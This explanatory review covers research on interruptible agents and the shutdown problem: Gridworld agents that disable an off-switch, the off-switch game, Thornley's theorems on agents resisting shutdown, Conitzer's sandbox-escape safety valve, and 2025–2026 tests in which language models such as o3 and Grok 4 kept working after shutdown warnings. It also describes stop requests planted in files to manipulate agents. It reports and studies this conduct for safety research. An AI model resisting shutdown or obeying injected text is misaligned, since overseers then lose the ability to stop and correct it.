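Langlois and Everitt demonstrated part of this with three levers that pay 1, 0 and −1. Their program mostly pulled whichever levers the agent's policy gave a low probability. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa learned to choose the best lever every time, so the program almost never pulled it. These methods averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst lever 65 per cent of the time and the best one 2 per cent of the time, and averaged 0.55. A basic policy-gradient method, a form of policy search, behaved differently from the others and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation for later work, so their analysis doesn't establish how policy search responds to an off-switch.

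### The off-switch and the whisky

Another of the Gridworlds shows a drawback of ignoring modifications. On its way to a gold coin worth 50 points, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points. If it does, it moves at random 90 per cent of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow drank the whisky. When they replaced its Q-learning update with a Sarsa update, it learned to walk around the flask.

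Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both worlds:

| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The Safe Sarsa result for the off-switch is the least reliable, because individual runs kept switching between strategies. Langlois and Everitt thought a fixed learning rate probably caused this.

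No algorithm behaves well in both worlds. In each, something replaces the agent's chosen actions with others. The designers want the agent to disregard this when an operator causes it and to take it into account when whisky does. But an algorithm that ignores such changes ignores both kinds. Q-learning values the situation after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so it treats the whisky as a gain of 5 points with no drawback. Ordinary Sarsa learns that it will stagger after drinking, and in the same way it learns that it will get stuck in the corridor.

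The designers can get round this if they know in advance which kind of disturbance they face. For an operator's override, the agent should record the action it actually took, as Rainbow did after the code change. For whisky, it should record the action it chose. Q-learning then treats staggering as part of the environment, like a slippery floor, and learns to avoid the flask. This works only if the disturbance depends on the policy solely through its action probabilities in the present situation, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. The designers must also classify the disturbances correctly. If they recorded a worn motor as an override, the robot wouldn't learn to look after its motors.

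### Handing control back to a drone

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies the modified-action model to drones. A remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system may take over a drone for a few seconds and then hand it back. The drone has patchy information about the traffic around it, so its neural network carries a memory from step to step. During an override, that memory keeps updating with the results of manoeuvres the network didn't select.

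They trained the network in a simulation, where a drone crosses a 20-metre square among up to ten moving aircraft. They then compared pairs of flights with the same starting conditions, one with an override and one without. With a standard network, the override led to a later collision in about 15 per cent of pairs where the uninterrupted flight had none. In about 23 per cent of pairs, it turned a successful flight into a failure.

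The memory itself caused part of the harm. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a drone that was still on its original course, collisions rose by 4.6 per cent. Wiping the memory at the end of an override increased the harm, because it also removed useful information about the traffic. A single 20-step (two-second) override did more harm than three separate 10-step overrides.

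Their remedy gives the network two more inputs: the action it proposed at the previous step, and a flag that shows whether somebody replaced that action. They tried three network designs with these inputs. At best, the designs cut later collisions by 74 per cent and lost missions by 69 per cent, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. In a small trial with a human operator, lost missions fell from about 65 per cent to between 21 and 25 per cent. All the tests were simulated, mostly with simplified two-dimensional flight.

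Conrad and colleagues want the drone to recover from overrides, not to predict them or to ignore them as Orseau and Armstrong's agent does. To help it recover, the flag indicates that an action has been replaced, but only after the fact. In training, overrides start at random times regardless of what the drone is doing, so it can do little to avoid them except finish sooner. During an override, the policy also gets no direct credit or blame for actions that it proposed but didn't carry out. However, its reward does include the consequences of overrides, and Conrad and colleagues did not test whether a drone would learn to avoid overrides triggered by its own behaviour.

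## Off-switch games, corrigibility and language models

The 2016 definition describes an agent that learns as though nobody will ever press the button again. It does not specify what an agent will do if it understands the button, can predict when somebody will press it, and plans accordingly.

An agent that meets the definition also falls well short of the corrigible agent of the 2015 paper. Suppose the quickest route through the warehouse runs over the button's cable. The robot neither gains nor loses anything by breaking the cable, so it takes that route until the cable wears through. It then has no reason to repair the cable or tell anyone. A corrigible agent would do one or the other, so its designers have to give it a reason to keep the button working.

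### Letting a person decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot tries to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that person wants. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

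Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A working off-switch therefore helps the robot achieve its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

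This depends on the person pressing the button for a reason. If lightning stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

People make mistakes, of course. If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which falls to 2 at e = 0.4. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its action gets 9 by acting and 9.5 − 10e by waiting, so it tolerates an error rate of only 5 per cent. In this example the robot defers for as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

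A flat error rate is a simplification. The person in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model errs mostly when little is at stake, and allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time and one worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

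σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope is how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, and a correction is a choice by the person that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if they were random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't be able to switch a robot off, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. But the same reasoning applies to any adult whom the robot judges less reliable than itself, and it depends on the robot's own estimates. Designers could keep the robot very unsure of itself, but that would make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from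 extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows how small the advantage of asking a human can be. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to Alice is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if Rob mishears Alice's answer at a rate m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m, so Rob will book without asking if m is above about 1.2 per cent. If the range is −40 to 60 instead, Rob will still ask even when it mishears almost a third of Alice's answers.

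Neth also questions whether an AI would always value the information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. The theorem that free information never hurts also assumes an agent certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. No real machine can do this exactly in every case, because it takes too much computation.

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the person knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and shows that, when information is private, even an AI that assists a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), however, a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

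### Three theorems about tampering

The robot in the off-switch game has to care what a person wants. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) covers agents with any goal. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is narrower than corrigibility, since the agent needn't repair a broken button. Thornley proved three theorems that suggest the task is still hard.

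In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These choices affect only the chance of a press. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. The assumptions look mild: the agent thinks at least one step ahead, favors better chances of outcomes it prefers, and has no objection to tampering as such.

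This result does not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second theorem implies that such agents are rare. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. To be useful, it must prefer five facts to four, four to three and so on, both in short runs that end early and in long ones. Assume too that it can compare any two outcomes, so that it either prefers one or ranks them equal. Then each short run can tie with at most one long run. With zero to five facts in each run, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long run. At most 6 of these can be ties, so in at least 30 the agent cares whether its run is short or long.

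Tampering usually takes time and energy, which might deter the agent. The third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to tamper anyway. A useful fact-finder should be patient enough to give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow. If it places no value on a day when it finds nothing, it must also prefer no facts today and 101 tomorrow to 50 today followed by shutdown. So it will give up a whole day's work to block the button. A more patient agent will give up more, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

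Thornley, like Soares and colleagues, doubts that the obvious remedy, training the agent to dislike tampering, would be enough. Training against one method after another, such as blocking the button or building a decoy, might produce separate aversions that don't cover other methods. The aversion might also be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity.

Thorstad replies with a story about a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Its preferences change when it is given a command, and Thornley's first theorem covers only cases where nobody has asked the agent to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, as in the off-switch game, and it also gives an agent that respects people's wishes a reason to comply.

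This is a good reply on behalf of agents that care at least somewhat about people. It hardly applies to a pure fact-finder, which would treat a request to stop only as evidence that somebody may be about to press the button. Thorstad answers that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that future agents will be that indifferent, because failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an urgent warning. That seems fair about the burden of proof, but it gives a designer no way to check which kind of agent training has produced.

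### An agent that doesn't care how long it runs

Thornley's own remedy, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. This drops the assumption that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Such an agent prefers five facts to four if both runs last two days, but has no preference between a two-day run and a three-day run, whatever they contain.

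Thornley's example is an agent that has ended up caring only about paperclips. The numbers below are the total paperclips it makes in each case:

| | If it stops after step 1 | If it stops after step 2 | Chance of reaching step 2 | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because the expected value of resisting is 1.8 and that of allowing shutdown is 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives 1 rather than 0 if the run is short and 3 rather than 2 if it is long, so the agent allows it. Resistance uses up resources that could have gone into paperclips, and its only benefit is a better chance of a longer run, which this agent doesn't value.

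This is attractive because it works even if training has given the agent the wrong goal. It also doesn't make the agent short-sighted. With some further conditions, the agent adds up the value of an option over the possible lengths and ignores how likely each length is. For example, an investment that pays nothing now and 3 dollars later scores 0 + 3 = 3, while taking 1 dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

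Thornley discusses several cases where the argument fails. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site, so there should be several buttons. It might build new agents that lack its indifference, although copying itself would be easier. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its power, and so expect 10 paperclips instead of 2 after resisting. Allowing shutdown is then no longer the better choice for both lengths. Thornley replies that success after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so an agent that reasoned this way would make only feeble attempts. The reply is ingenious, but it relies on the agent having a feeble option.

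Thorstad objects to the performance these agents give up, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind in a grid world where the agent collects coins and can step on a button that makes the game longer. A conventional agent presses the button whenever that leads to more coins. The trained agents chose at random between short and long games, and would do so however many coins the long game offered. Thorstad compares them to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they are jailed, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

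Thornley anticipates this kind of complaint and replies that the tax dodger has made a mistake because they would rather be free and poorer than in jail and richer, whereas the agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one. So the agent isn't irrational, but its owner may still want the coins. For instance, if a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a cleaning robot of this kind has no reason to spend a minute plugging itself in.

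### An agent that wants to stop

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes further and makes shutdown the AI's main goal. Its secondary goal is to do useful work when it can't shut itself down. Martin and colleagues had discussed the idea in 2016, and Goldstein and Robinson had done so more recently.

Conitzer puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a shutdown button sits just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Any ability that would worry the designers should also give the AI a quick way to reach the button. If they worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public web page that switches the AI off when it visits, and tell the AI the address. An AI that gains such access will then visit the page and shut down.

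The best argument for the scheme is that nobody has to notice the danger in time or be willing to switch off a machine that is making them money. Alarms that look for dangerous behaviour usually have to catch an AI that may be hiding it, whereas this AI has an incentive to set off the alarm. Designers can also combine the scheme with other safety methods.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the scheme works, but admits that its four assumptions are strong. First, for every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Second, developers must test an AI with abilities between the two before they build anything stronger. Third, that AI must go straight to the button. Fourth, people must then stop building stronger ones. The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted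 to make the button harder to reach. Society might also come to depend on an AI that works for years and then finds its way out of the inner sandbox.

Conitzer's design also deliberately violates the 2015 condition against the AI causing the button to be pressed, and it relies on the AI taking the easy route to the button rather than a harmful one.

### When the stop request is text

Most of today's AI agents are language models, which read and write text, including commands for a computer to run. Orseau and Armstrong didn't write about such agents, so we can only infer how far their theorems apply, and they don't seem to apply directly. In the 2016 scheme, the button replaces the agent's action, but a language model usually receives a stop request as one more message and then chooses its own reply. In the paper's terms, that message is an observation, and obeying it is part of the agent's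 own policy.

The learning conditions don't hold either. A language model on a long task will rarely see exactly the same text twice, so it can't keep trying every action in every situation, and its developers usually don't train it by updating a table of values. An operator can still override the model by killing the program from outside. But if developers then trained the model on rewards from the interrupted runs, they would again have to ask what it learns from being interrupted.

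Experimenters have mostly asked the simpler question of whether the model stops. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), whose work Thorstad summarises, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would start a script to shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

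An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown mattered more than any other instruction brought its rate down to 2 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that resistance in three leading models disappeared once the instructions explained exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance also disappeared when the models were told they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased resistance in a model trying to survive. Thorstad reasonably concludes that much of the effect came from unclear instructions in a single harmless task.

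In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop and observed what a model did next. The request might be a plain instruction, a warning that the budget was nearly used up, or news that somebody had cancelled the task. They gave the model a tool to check the request's digital signature, so that it could tell a real operator from an impostor. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 tasks, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points.

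On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of software repair tests, 3.6 per cent of command-line tests and 1.4 per cent of tests on recorded conversations with real developers. The rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model that anyone can download, carried on in 11.7 per cent of the command-line tests, while four of the seven models stayed at or below 1.1 per cent on both the command-line and repair tests.

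Uncertainty about the sender doesn't explain all of this. In the developer conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. The reasons models gave were often mundane. Some said they were going to submit finished work first, and Kimi K3 responded to a budget warning by hurrying to apply its fix. Many gave no reason and issued the next command. The tests score a single step in a replayed recording, so they are better evidence that models put their task first than that they would actively resist.

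Biyani and colleagues also ran the requests without any means of checking them. Failures rose in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. They then hid a fake request, in the name of a human overseer, inside files and database results that the model read during its task. Here the right response is to carry on. The command-line results were:

| Model | Ignored a genuine but unverifiable request | Stopped for a planted request |
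| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the genuine requests came in six wordings and the planted ones used only the wording that models obeyed most readily when it was genuine. Still, the models that stopped most reliably for their operators were mostly the easiest for a stranger to stop. Orseau and Armstrong remarked in 2016 that an agent shouldn't be interruptible by just anyone. In their scheme, that depends on who can reach the button. When a model receives stop requests as text, anyone who can get text in front of it can try to stop it, so the model needs a way to check who sent the request.

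The 2026 debate over physical and legal kill switches and the principle of interruptibility in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research are both about whether the button works at all. A switch that cuts off an agent's credentials, such as the one Axios described, does not depend on the model reading a message or agreeing with it, but somebody has to decide to use it. Conitzer warns that people may misjudge the danger or be unwilling to give up the benefits.
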